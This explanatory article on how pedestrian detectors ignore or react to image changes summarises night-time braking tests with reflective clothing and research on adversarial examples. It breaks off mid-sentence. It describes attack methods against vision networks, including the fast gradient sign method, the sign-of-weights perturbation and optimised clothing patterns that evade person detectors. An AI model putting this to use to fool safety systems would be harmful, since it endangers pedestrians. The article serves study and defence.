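# Differences between what people and vision models ignore, and the risks for pedestrian detection in cars

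## What people and pedestrian detectors each ignore

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in camera images. Many new cars have one that uses a camera behind the windscreen and sends its output to the automatic braking system. Suppose such a car approaches a crossing where a woman in a red coat is walking. The driver and the camera have nearly the same view of her. The driver sees a person and slows down. The detector produces a short list of rectangles, one of which should surround the woman.

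A driver and a pedestrian detector both ignore some of what is in view. If a pedestrian's coat were a different color, the driver would still slow down, and a good detector would still draw a rectangle around the pedestrian. The car may fail to brake for a person if a change that the driver disregards makes the rectangle disappear. It may also brake for something that isn't a person if the rectangle stays after a change that is obvious to the driver.

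### Invariance and sensitivity

A system is *invariant* to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and *sensitive* to the change if its output changes. A useful detector needs both properties, because it has to ignore changes in coat colour but respond to the arrival of a person. A program that outputs "no person" for every image is invariant to every change, so it is useless as a detector.

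It is hard to ignore irrelevant changes while still noticing important ones, because the size of a change in the pixels is a poor guide to its importance. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) call this the selectivity–invariance dilemma. Two photographs of Samoyeds (a white, wolf-like breed of dog) in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds may look nearly alike. A program that only adds up weighted pixel values cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. The same problem arises on roads. A man in a yellow raincoat at noon and the same man in a black coat at night have almost no pixel values in common. The pixels that matter can also be a tiny part of the image. A child far down the road may fill only 20 by 50 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame, about one pixel in two thousand.

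*Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* notes that one object can cast an endless number of light patterns on the human retina, depending on its distance, position, lighting, viewing angle and background. People still recognise the object within about a tenth of a second. According to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, cells late in the macaque visual system respond selectively to complex objects and tolerate changes in position, size and pose. So a driver and a detector both need some mixture of invariance and sensitivity, but they won't necessarily end up with the same one.

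Engineers train a detector on a large set of images that people have labelled. They compute the error between the network's scores and the desired scores, then adjust the network's weights (internal numbers that may run to hundreds of millions) in small steps to reduce the error. LeCun and colleagues write that the first layer of a trained network typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects. Higher layers amplify what helps to tell the categories apart and damp the rest. Training determines what is damped, and engineers neither specify it nor have a list of it.

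### From pixels to a list of boxes

The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector's output as a set of triples (b, c, s). Here b is a box described by four numbers (two for position, one each for width and height), c is a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A detector receives an image as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. It commonly processes each frame of a video separately. For example, the pipeline in *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians at night, splits video into frames and runs the YOLOv8 detector on each one.

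A neural network then transforms the grids, layer by layer, into maps of features, which it uses to compute candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN does this in two stages. It first lays template boxes (typically nine, in three sizes and three shapes) over every position of the feature map and scores each for whether it contains an object of any kind. It then passes the better ones to a second network stage that assigns classes and adjusts the edges. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") does everything in one pass. Its original version divided the image into 7 by 7 cells and computed two boxes for each cell, 98 in all, at 45 frames a second. The design that made it fast also kept it from separately detecting several small objects whose centres fell in the same cell, such as members of a family on a distant pavement. Gammelli and colleagues write that later versions have dealt with many of these limitations.

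The original YOLO computes its confidence score by multiplying the probability that the box holds an object, the probability of the class given that there is an object, and a measure of how well the box fits. A low value for any of these lowers a person's score. Factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.58. If an unusual coat lowers the class probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the score halves to about 0.29.

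The *NightSteps* pipeline then applies a threshold, discarding boxes that score below 0.35. This keeps the pedestrian scored at 0.58 but drops the one at 0.29, even though the network's output weakly indicated a person. A low enough threshold would have kept both, along with any lamp posts and bins that also scored 0.29.

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person, and *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. For example, if two boxes of equal height are each 60 pixels wide and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share a strip 40 pixels wide out of a total of 80, so their overlap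 is 0.5. If the limit is 0.45, non-maximum suppression deletes the box with the lower score, even when the boxes surround two different people standing close together.

*Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes a detector that uses data from roadside laser scanners rather than cameras. Its step for removing duplicate detections used an overlap limit of 0.3, which deleted real people who stood next to each other. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians alone increased the mean average precision, a summary score for accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.075 to 0.43. Switching the step off lowered the score to 0.038, presumably because the duplicates came back. These figures are for one system, but a camera detector that uses the same step can lose people in the same way. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues more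 generally that fixed limits ignore crowding and people who partly hide one another, and that they often delete valid detections or keep false ones.

Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. DETR, for instance, fills a fixed number of slots, each with either one box or "no object". But most detectors that use convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small filters across the whole image) still rely on it, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper on a design that avoids it.

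The detector's final output is the list. In *NightSteps*, each entry holds the coordinates of a box, its score, and a number that links the same pedestrian from frame to frame. The list leaves out the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the face and the weather. The detector is supposed to discard these details, but it may discard other information with them.

### Definitions

The formal definitions are simpler if we reduce the detector's final list to a single answer about whether there is a person on the crossing. Let x be an image from the car's camera, and let f(x) be "person" if the list has a pedestrian box on the crossing and "no person" if it has none. Let O(x) be the *human label*, the answer people give for the same image. (O stands for "oracle", a common term in research papers for the standard of correctness.) The detector is right about x when f(x) = O(x).

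Now start from an image x that the detector gets right, and change it into another image x′.

- x′ is a *sensitivity-based adversarial example* if f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x). The detector's answer has changed and the human label has not.
- x′ is an *invariance-based adversarial example* if O(x′) ≠ O(x) while f(x′) = f(x). The human label has changed and the detector's answer has not.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the invariance-based definition when research dealt mostly with tiny perturbations that flip a network's answer. In this definition, "the same output" can mean that x and x′ share the final answer or, more strictly, the scores for every class or all the activations of some layer inside the network. The *pre-image* is the set of all images that agree with x in the chosen respect, and an invariance-based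 example is an image in that set that people label differently from x.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looks only at the final answer and tightens the definition in two other ways. It gives O an extra "garbage" label for images that people cannot classify, and excludes changes that lead to that label. If mud covers the whole lens, the human label changes from "person" to "can't tell", so the case does not count even if the detector still outputs "person". The paper also requires x′ to lie within a distance ε of x under some measure of pixel change. Researchers also use this kind of *norm bound* with sensitivity-based examples, to ensure that the altered image still looks the same to people. The bound is poorly suited to road scenes, because a new coat can alter thousands of pixels without changing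 the label, while the distant child alters only about one in two thousand and does change it.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) sorts changes by the human label alone. The rows of the following table do the same, and the columns show how the detector reacts.

| | Detector's answer changes | Detector's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Human label changes | A person steps out onto an empty crossing, and a box appears. Correct. | A flat projected figure takes the place of a real person, and the box stays. Invariance-based error. |
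| Human label stays the same | A pedestrian swaps a plain shirt for a patterned one, and the box disappears. Sensitivity-based error. | A pedestrian's coat changes from red to blue, and the box stays. Correct. |

People can see the pattern on a shirt and the colour of a coat, but changing either doesn't alter their answer about whether a person is there. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change "semantic" if it alters the human label and "nuisance" if it doesn't. The same change can be either, depending on the question. For a program that looks for road workers by their orange jackets, a change in coat colour would be semantic.

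In physical trials for *AdvTiles* (2026), clothing with a pattern designed by an optimisation program evaded person detectors indoors and outdoors, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

### One picture, two starting points

The table makes the two errors look like opposites. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they can be the very same picture. Take three images from one camera at one crossing:

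| Image | Human label, O | Detector's answer, f |
|---|---|---|
| A: a person in a plain shirt | person | person |
| B: the empty crossing | no person | no person |
| C: a person in the patterned shirt | person | no person |

From A to C, the human label stays at "person" but the detector's answer changes to "no person", so C is a sensitivity-based example. From B to C, a person appears and the human label changes, but the detector still answers "no person", so C is also an invariance-based example. Both terms describe the same mistake, f(C) ≠ O(C), and differ only in which picture C is compared with.

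The projected figure is the reverse case. Projecting it onto an empty crossing changes the detector's answer to "person", but people still label the scene "no person". If a real person then replaces the projection on the same spot, the human label changes to "person" and the detector's answer stays the same.

Any wrong answer can be described as an error of either sensitivity or invariance. If the detector outputs k for an image whose human label is j, the error is one of sensitivity when we compare the image with one labeled j that the detector gets right, and one of invariance when we compare it with one labeled k that the detector gets right. These comparisons require only that the detector gets at least one image of each label right.

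However, the symmetry doesn't hold when a norm bound limits the size of changes, and Jacobsen and colleagues make their claim only for changes without a size limit. Suppose the bound allows at most 2,000 pixels to change, the shirt covers 1,200 pixels, and the whole person covers 5,000. Then C can be reached from A but not from B, so only the sensitivity-based description applies.

Dropping the bound also has a drawback. Tramèr and colleagues object that if only the final answer matters and changes can be any size, every image a model gets wrong counts as an invariance-based example, even if nobody altered it. Every missed pedestrian would qualify, because the detector gives the same answer as it would for an empty road. That label would be correct, but an engineer would learn nothing from it beyond the fact that the detector missed the pedestrian.

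The distinction between the two descriptions is still useful because they lead to different investigations. Someone going from A to C would ask what about the shirt lowers the score, while someone going from B to C would ask why a head, two legs and a walking body were not enough to raise it.

### Attacks, accidents and the human standard

An adversarial example in the strict sense needs an adversary. Jacobsen and colleagues define perturbation-based examples as altered images produced by an algorithm, and the broadest definition that Tramèr and colleagues cite is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Many failures involve no attacker. Low sun, rain on the lens, a person bending over a pram, or a coat that happens to match the hedge behind it can each give f(x) ≠ O(x), and the detector then misses the person just as it does with the optimised shirt.

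A missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not anyone intended the failure, but intent matters a great deal when estimating the risk. Attackers search for the worst case, so a high success rate among attacks doesn't measure how often detectors miss people in ordinary traffic. A good record in ordinary traffic is also weak evidence about what a determined attacker could find.

All of these definitions depend on O, which researchers usually determine by a vote in experiments. Tramèr and colleagues asked a group of people to label altered images of handwritten digits, and counted an image's label as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new one. There are two good reasons to use human judgement as the standard for pedestrian detection. People label the training images, so detectors are trained to agree with people. People also share the road with the car, and someone who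 steps onto a crossing in a brightly patterned shirt reasonably expects an approaching car to slow down, because a human driver who saw the shirt would also see the person wearing it.

Drivers also overlook pedestrians, particularly in the dark. Someone labelling still images at a desk has far more time than a driver at 50 km/h, so O is closer to careful judgement than to what a driver would notice in the moment. That judgement can still be wrong. If the people labelling a night-time frame cannot see a pedestrian in black, they will label it "no person". A detector that picks her out from a faint difference in brightness then counts as mistaken under every definition above, even though it is right for the purpose of braking.

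## Reflective clothing and automatic braking: two track tests

Drivers have difficulty seeing pedestrians in black at night, and the usual remedy is clothing that reflects headlamp light. Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, an advice page for parents, gives figures from the foundation of the German motoring club ADAC. In the dark, people in dark clothing are visible from 25 metres, in light clothing from 40 and in reflective clothing from 140. A car at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time.

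Reflective clothing changes the image a great deal, but it makes the wearer easier for people to recognise as a person. A car that brakes for a pedestrian in black should brake at least as readily for the same pedestrian in reflective strips. Two American organisations tested this on closed tracks and found that some cars braked less readily for the pedestrian in reflective strips.

### The IIHS test

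The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. It published the results in January 2025, and *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes the method. Each car had pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which responds to people in the car's path. All three systems used at least one forward-facing camera, and two also used radar.

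The cars approached a crossing at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized dummy moved across it from one side or the other. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, at the major joints and on the limbs
- white clothing

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, so they sent light back towards its source and looked bright to a driver behind the headlamps. Lamps lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the US government recommends 20. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs that paired high beams with the black outfit. Kidd and Spivey tested each combination up to three times, stopping early if two runs in a row gave almost no braking or almost a full stop, for a total of 167 runs.

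The table shows how much speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average before reaching the dummy, using the low-beam figures in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A value of 100% would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
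| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting. Even in that run, the car slowed by more than 80% before the collision.

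The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. These are the most quoted figures from the study, but they combine results for all the outfits and include any contact, however slow. They mostly show that the two systems performed poorly at night. Measuring the effect of clothing requires comparing one outfit with another.

The cleanest comparison is between plain black and black with strips, because only the strips differ. With 20 lux of lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84% for plain black and the Honda by 39%, but neither slowed when the strips were added. With no road lighting, the Honda didn't slow for either outfit, so its results can't show whether the strips did any harm. The study averaged just over two runs per combination, so the zeros for strips are based on roughly a dozen runs for each car. Kidd and Spivey call their work a case study and did no significance tests.

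Extra brightness alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. On an unlit road, high beams raised the speed reduction for the black outfit from 0% to 40% in the Honda and from 30% to 68% in the Mazda. The Honda also did far better with white clothing than with black once the crossing was lit. The Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing in the two darker conditions, but less in the brightest. The Honda never slowed for the jacket.

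### Why strips on the limbs help people

A driver may notice a bright patch far ahead without knowing whether it is a pedestrian's jacket, a road sign or a bin. Reflective strips at the wrists, knees and ankles can help drivers recognise a pedestrian, because the strips move in the pattern of someone walking. People are very good at recognising this pattern, called *biological motion*, even when they can see little of the body. Kidd and Spivey cite several earlier studies in which reflective material on the joints and limbs made pedestrians more conspicuous to drivers at night.

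A single camera frame contains no motion, so the same strips appear in it as a few short bright bars with dark gaps between them. A detector that processes each frame separately, as many do, cannot use the swing of the limbs from one frame to the next. That would explain why the strips didn't help the Honda and the Mazda, but both cars did worse with the strips than with plain black clothing, so the strips must also have interfered with detection in some way. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". This is a guess, and IIHS says that it isn't clear why the two systems struggled.

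The guess did not cover how cars would react to real work clothing. Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, which might fill in the gaps between the strips and restore the outline of a body.

### The AAA test

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested clothing of this kind in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (October 2025). The tests used four cars: a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. AAA dressed an adult dummy first in ordinary non-reflective clothing, then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material. The second outfit met ANSI Class 3, an American standard for high-visibility clothing.

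Each car approached at 40 km/h while the dummy crossed at walking pace on a robotic platform. The driver held the accelerator steady until the car gave a collision warning, then released the pedal within half a second and did not brake. AAA made five valid runs for each combination of car and outfit, by day and again at night with low beams and no street lighting.

At night, whenever a car gave a warning, it also braked automatically, so the table combines the two under "reaction".

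| Car, at night | Reacted: ordinary clothing | Reacted: high-visibility | Avoided collision: ordinary clothing | Avoided collision: high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

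With high-visibility clothing on the dummy, the Accord went from reacting in most runs to hitting the dummy at full speed in all five. Pooled over the four cars, however, the share of collisions avoided rose slightly, from 60% to 65%. That average is a poor guide to a road worker's risk, because a worker meets one car at a time and the Camry's good record doesn't protect someone in front of an Accord. The direction of the pooled result also depends on the measure, since the total number of reactions fell from 17 to 15.

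By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs and started braking about 11 to 12 metres away, whichever outfit the dummy wore. The colour and cut of the clothing therefore did not impair its braking in daylight. This suggests that the failures at night came from headlamp light reflecting off the material, although darkness may also have left the system so little margin that a smaller disturbance was enough. The bright cloth did not prevent those failures. AAA tested neither a Mazda nor a Subaru.

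Avoiding the dummy is a rough measure of detecting it. In daylight, the Model 3 warned the driver about the dummy in ordinary clothing in all five runs but never braked automatically. It avoided the dummy in three runs, by 14 to 22 centimetres, only because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. A driver who hadn't reacted to the warning would presumably have hit the dummy every time.

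### What five runs can prove

Five runs per outfit is a small number, and an exact calculation shows how small. Suppose that clothing made no difference to the Accord at night. It reacted in 3 of its 10 runs, and there are 120 ways to choose 3 runs out of 10, all equally likely on this assumption. In 10 of the 120, all three reactions fall among the five runs with ordinary clothing:

P = C(5,3) / C(10,3) = 10/120 ≈ 8%

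So chance alone would produce a split this unfavourable to high-visibility clothing about one time in twelve (8%). Researchers commonly require less than 5% before they call a difference significant. The calculation is also one-sided, and counting the opposite result, three reactions to high-visibility clothing and none to ordinary clothing, doubles the figure to about 17%. Singling out the Accord after seeing the results of four cars weakens the evidence a little more.

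The evidence that high-visibility clothing helped the Malibu is weaker still. The car avoided 1 collision when the dummy wore ordinary clothing and 3 when it wore high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, a gain at least that large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The car braked slightly later on average with high-visibility clothing, at about 7.5 metres from the dummy, compared with 7.9 metres in the four ordinary-clothing runs in which it braked.

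AAA describes the Accord's result as a "complete loss of detection", which is accurate for the five runs. But five runs are too few to show that the car would always fail under those conditions, because a system that reacted 45% of the time would still fail all five runs in about one of every twenty such tests. AAA also always tested ordinary clothing first, so anything else that changed during the evening would look like an effect of the clothes.

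An earlier IIHS test makes the Accord's result more believable. In that test, a different team used another Honda model and other garments, and the car did not brake at all for the reflective jacket or the strips. The two cars may not share the same software, but the similar results make chance a less likely explanation.

### The manufacturers' replies and a later test

Honda and Mazda both sent statements about the IIHS study to Streetsblog USA for *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, especially for pedestrians at night. Honda said it would closely analyse the "non-standard pedestrian AEB testing". That description is fair, since the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned "advanced" in the night-time version of the standard test, one grade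 below the Forester's "superior". Neither company disputed the findings or explained them.

ADAC's *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (October 2026) describes a night test of six other cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective work clothing. All six also detected a child in dark clothing, but all except the Mercedes failed when the child wore reflective clothing and carried a schoolbag. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes also had trouble with the work clothing, warning late or braking too little. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to Honda and Mazda, though they can't show whether either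 company has fixed anything.

ADAC's baseline for each car was the highest speed at which it could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing. Every car was therefore working at its limit, where a small loss of performance is enough to cause a collision. This can't fully explain the collisions, because no car hit the adult dummy in the vest. For the child dummy, ADAC changed the clothes and added a bag at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The press release also doesn't give the number of runs.

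ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem, its spokesman Fabian Faehrmann said in wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. This fits the difference between the vest and the work clothing, and also the results for the Mazda, which slowed for a reflective jacket but not for strips on the arms and legs. It fits the other results in AAA's test less well, because the CR-V did not slow for the jacket either, and the Camry and Model 3 coped with reflective trousers.

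ADAC and Kidd both advise people to keep wearing reflective clothing. Automatic braking is a backup for a driver who fails to brake, and a driver who sees a pedestrian at 140 metres rather than 25 is much less likely to need it. ADAC judges the safety gain to be much larger than the added risk of the clothing interfering with automatic braking. The visibility figures make this plausible, though none of these tests compared the two effects.

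### Where the fault could lie

These results resemble sensitivity-based errors, but the tests measured the response of a whole car, and the failure could have occurred at several points. The camera might adjust its exposure to the bright strips and record the rest of the body as black. The network might produce a box whose score falls below the threshold. The camera and the radar might give conflicting readings, or the braking software might wait too long for confirmation. In each case, an observer might see only that the car gave no warning and didn't brake.

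Kidd and Spivey write that the hardware may be insufficient or the algorithms "too brittle". They add that the standard test dummy may encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. ADAC blames how the systems classify road users more than the sensors, and expects that software updates could often fix the problem. However, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, ADAC did not determine the specific cause in each car. The ADAC sample included cars with cameras alone and cars with cameras and radar, so the failures don't point to one type of sensor. The 2023 Forester handled the strips, but its hardware and software both differed from the other cars', so its success doesn't show which of the two caused their failures.

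Both American teams measured the cars' motion and filmed the runs with their own cameras. AAA also used a microphone in the cabin to record when the warning sounded. Neither team reports what the car's own camera recorded or which boxes its detector produced. With that data, an engineer could paint out the reflective strips in the recorded frames, run the same detector again, and see whether the missing box appeared.

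## Why networks react to details people disregard

The track tests could show only that a car failed to react. Researchers who run a network on their own computer can change its input pixel by pixel, record every score, and search for the smallest change that alters the network's output. Some of the changes they found are too faint for people to see, while others are visible but trivial, such as moving the whole picture two pixels to the left.

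### Small changes that add up

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The method takes an image that a network classifies correctly and uses an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that makes the network give it a chosen wrong label. Changes found this way made AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

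Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes optimised to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Some images altered this way also fooled other networks. In a test of two small networks that made no errors on the original images, 7% of the images made to fool the first also fooled the second, and 20% of those made to fool the second also fooled the first. Random noise slightly stronger than the optimised changes fooled neither network.

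Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why the direction of a change matters so much. Consider a model that computes its score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This change is written η = ε sign(w). Every term then pushes the score in the same direction:

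w·(x + η) − w·x = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here m is the average absolute value of the weights, and n is the number of pixel values. Reversing the signs of η lowers the score by the same amount.

A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 6,220,800. Let ε be one brightness level, 1/255, and let m be 0.001. The score then shifts by 0.001 × 6,220,800 / 255, or about 24. If a score of 12 meant that the model was more than 99.999% confident that a person was present, an attack that changed no pixel value by more than one level would lower the score to about −12 and make the model equally confident that nobody was there.

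If the signs were random instead, most of the terms would cancel. With weights of similar size, the typical shift would be about εm√n, or 0.01. The attack is therefore √n times as strong as random noise of the same size, about 2,500 times in this example. A model for large images might well have smaller weights than the value of m chosen here, which would lower the figure of 24 but not the ratio of 2,500.

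Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model of almost exactly this kind, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Raising or lowering every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever was worse for the model's accuracy, increased the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole aren't linear. The *fast gradient sign method* attacks a network using the gradient, which measures how much the network's error rises when each pixel value increases slightly. It changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. A single step made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network trained on images with random noise of the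 same size still misclassified 86.2%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. It examined networks whose output is exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, with a different slope in each region. An image and its attacked version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore not linear all the way from one image to the other. This finding doesn't explain why a one-step attack that assumes such linearity works so well. Perhaps the slope changes along the way but its direction stays roughly the same.

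The linear account also does not explain why training produces such weights. In the model for 3s and 7s, the most damaging pattern looked unrelated to either digit to people who saw it.

### Patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the labels but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for correct answers, whether it gets them from a pair of legs or a faint regularity in the pixels.

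Let y be +1 for images with a person and −1 for images without one. A *feature* is a function h that computes a number h(x) from an image x, scaled to average zero over all images. It is *useful* if the average of y·h(x) is positive, meaning h tends to be high when a person is present and low otherwise. It is *robustly useful* if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is *non-robust*.

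For example, suppose y·h(x) averages 0.9 for one feature and 0.2 for another, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. After the attack, the first feature still averages 0.4, but the second averages −0.3, so it now predicts the wrong answer on average. A network trained only for accuracy would use both features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of labelled photographs.
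2. Pick a wrong label for each photograph, and alter the photograph very slightly until the network gives it that label.
3. Store the altered photograph under the wrong label. To people, the new collection looks like the old one with all the labels wrong.
4. Train a new network on this collection, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The wrong labels were either random or set by a fixed rule that gave every photograph of one class the same wrong label. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet collection.

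| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content is misleading. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", a network that learned from visible shapes would label the test cats as dogs and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something about real cats from alterations that people could hardly see.

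### Objections to the experiment

The alterations might have contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple model using only features that remain predictive when an image is changed slightly. Trained on the random labels, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so part of that result may come from such traces. Trained on the fixed-rule labels, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the traces do not explain the fixed-rule result.

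Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use predictive patterns. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still answered correctly. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images from a standard attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used the standard attack.

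So at least some adversarial examples come from quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this in a footnote and claimed only that non-robust features are one cause. Fixing every quirk would leave that cause in place. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two kinds as separate problems. The difference matters for an attacker who doesn't have a copy of a particular car's network, because only patterns that networks share are likely to work on it.

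Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything other than learning from labels. They trained networks in several ways on images that contained only these features. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, training with labels reached 65% of the accuracy it achieved with normal images, but a method that learns by removing noise from images reached only 14% of its own. With robust features, both reached more than 85%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Engineers train pedestrian detectors with labels, so these shortcuts remain a risk there.

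*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the hidden patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A detector might similarly rely on the edge of a pedestrian's shoe. People can see the shoe too, but they would still recognise the pedestrian if that edge were slightly blurred.

### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is based on *superposition*, which means that a layer can represent more features than it has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker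 can slightly activate many features whose combined effect on one target feature is large. Small effects add up as they do in the linear account, but they come from features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis built toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them on attacked examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image-recognition network, they could test only whether this training reduces superposition, and an indirect measure suggested that it does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the idea to vision transformers, a newer family of networks, but notes that its experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make networks vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

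The two accounts may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used an artificial dataset whose non-robust features were known in advance, and found that training on attacked images made the network drop exactly those features. In real photographs, the non-robust features are not known in advance. Gorton and Lewis write that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

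### Texture and shape

Networks rely on some details that are plainly visible to people. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answer by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

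The usual summary of the test is a network's *shape bias*:

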